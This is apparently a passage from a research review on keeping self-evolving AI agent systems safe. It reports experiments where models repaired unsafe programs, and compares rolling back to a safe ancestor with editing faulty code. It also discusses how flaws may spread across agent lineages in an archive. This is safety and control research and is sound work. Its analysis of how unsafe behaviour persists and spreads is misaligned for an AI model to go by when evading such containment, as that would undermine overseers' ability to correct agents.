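The closest evidence comes from the permission experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which models tried to repair 42 programs that had become unsafe. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty code, but only one was when they started again from the original safe program. The advantage was largest for Qwen3 Coder, one of the three models, while another repaired its programs from either starting point. Going back to a safe ancestor can therefore make repair easier, but it discards the improvements made since.

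The system also needs a safe program to run while the repair continues. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the safety tests. A system that kept its current program when it rejected the replacements stayed unsafe in all 14, while one that returned to the original program was safe in all of them.

A system could return to earlier programs and still keep some of the gains. In a larger experiment, one system went back to the stored versions that passed the current tests. It ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the tests.

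Removing every descendant of a flawed agent may be unnecessary, because some may have repaired the flaw. It may also be insufficient, because agents in Group-Evolving Agents and the Mendel Gödel Machine can learn from other lineages, so a flaw could spread beyond the clade where it began. Researchers would then need to test the rest of the archive too.
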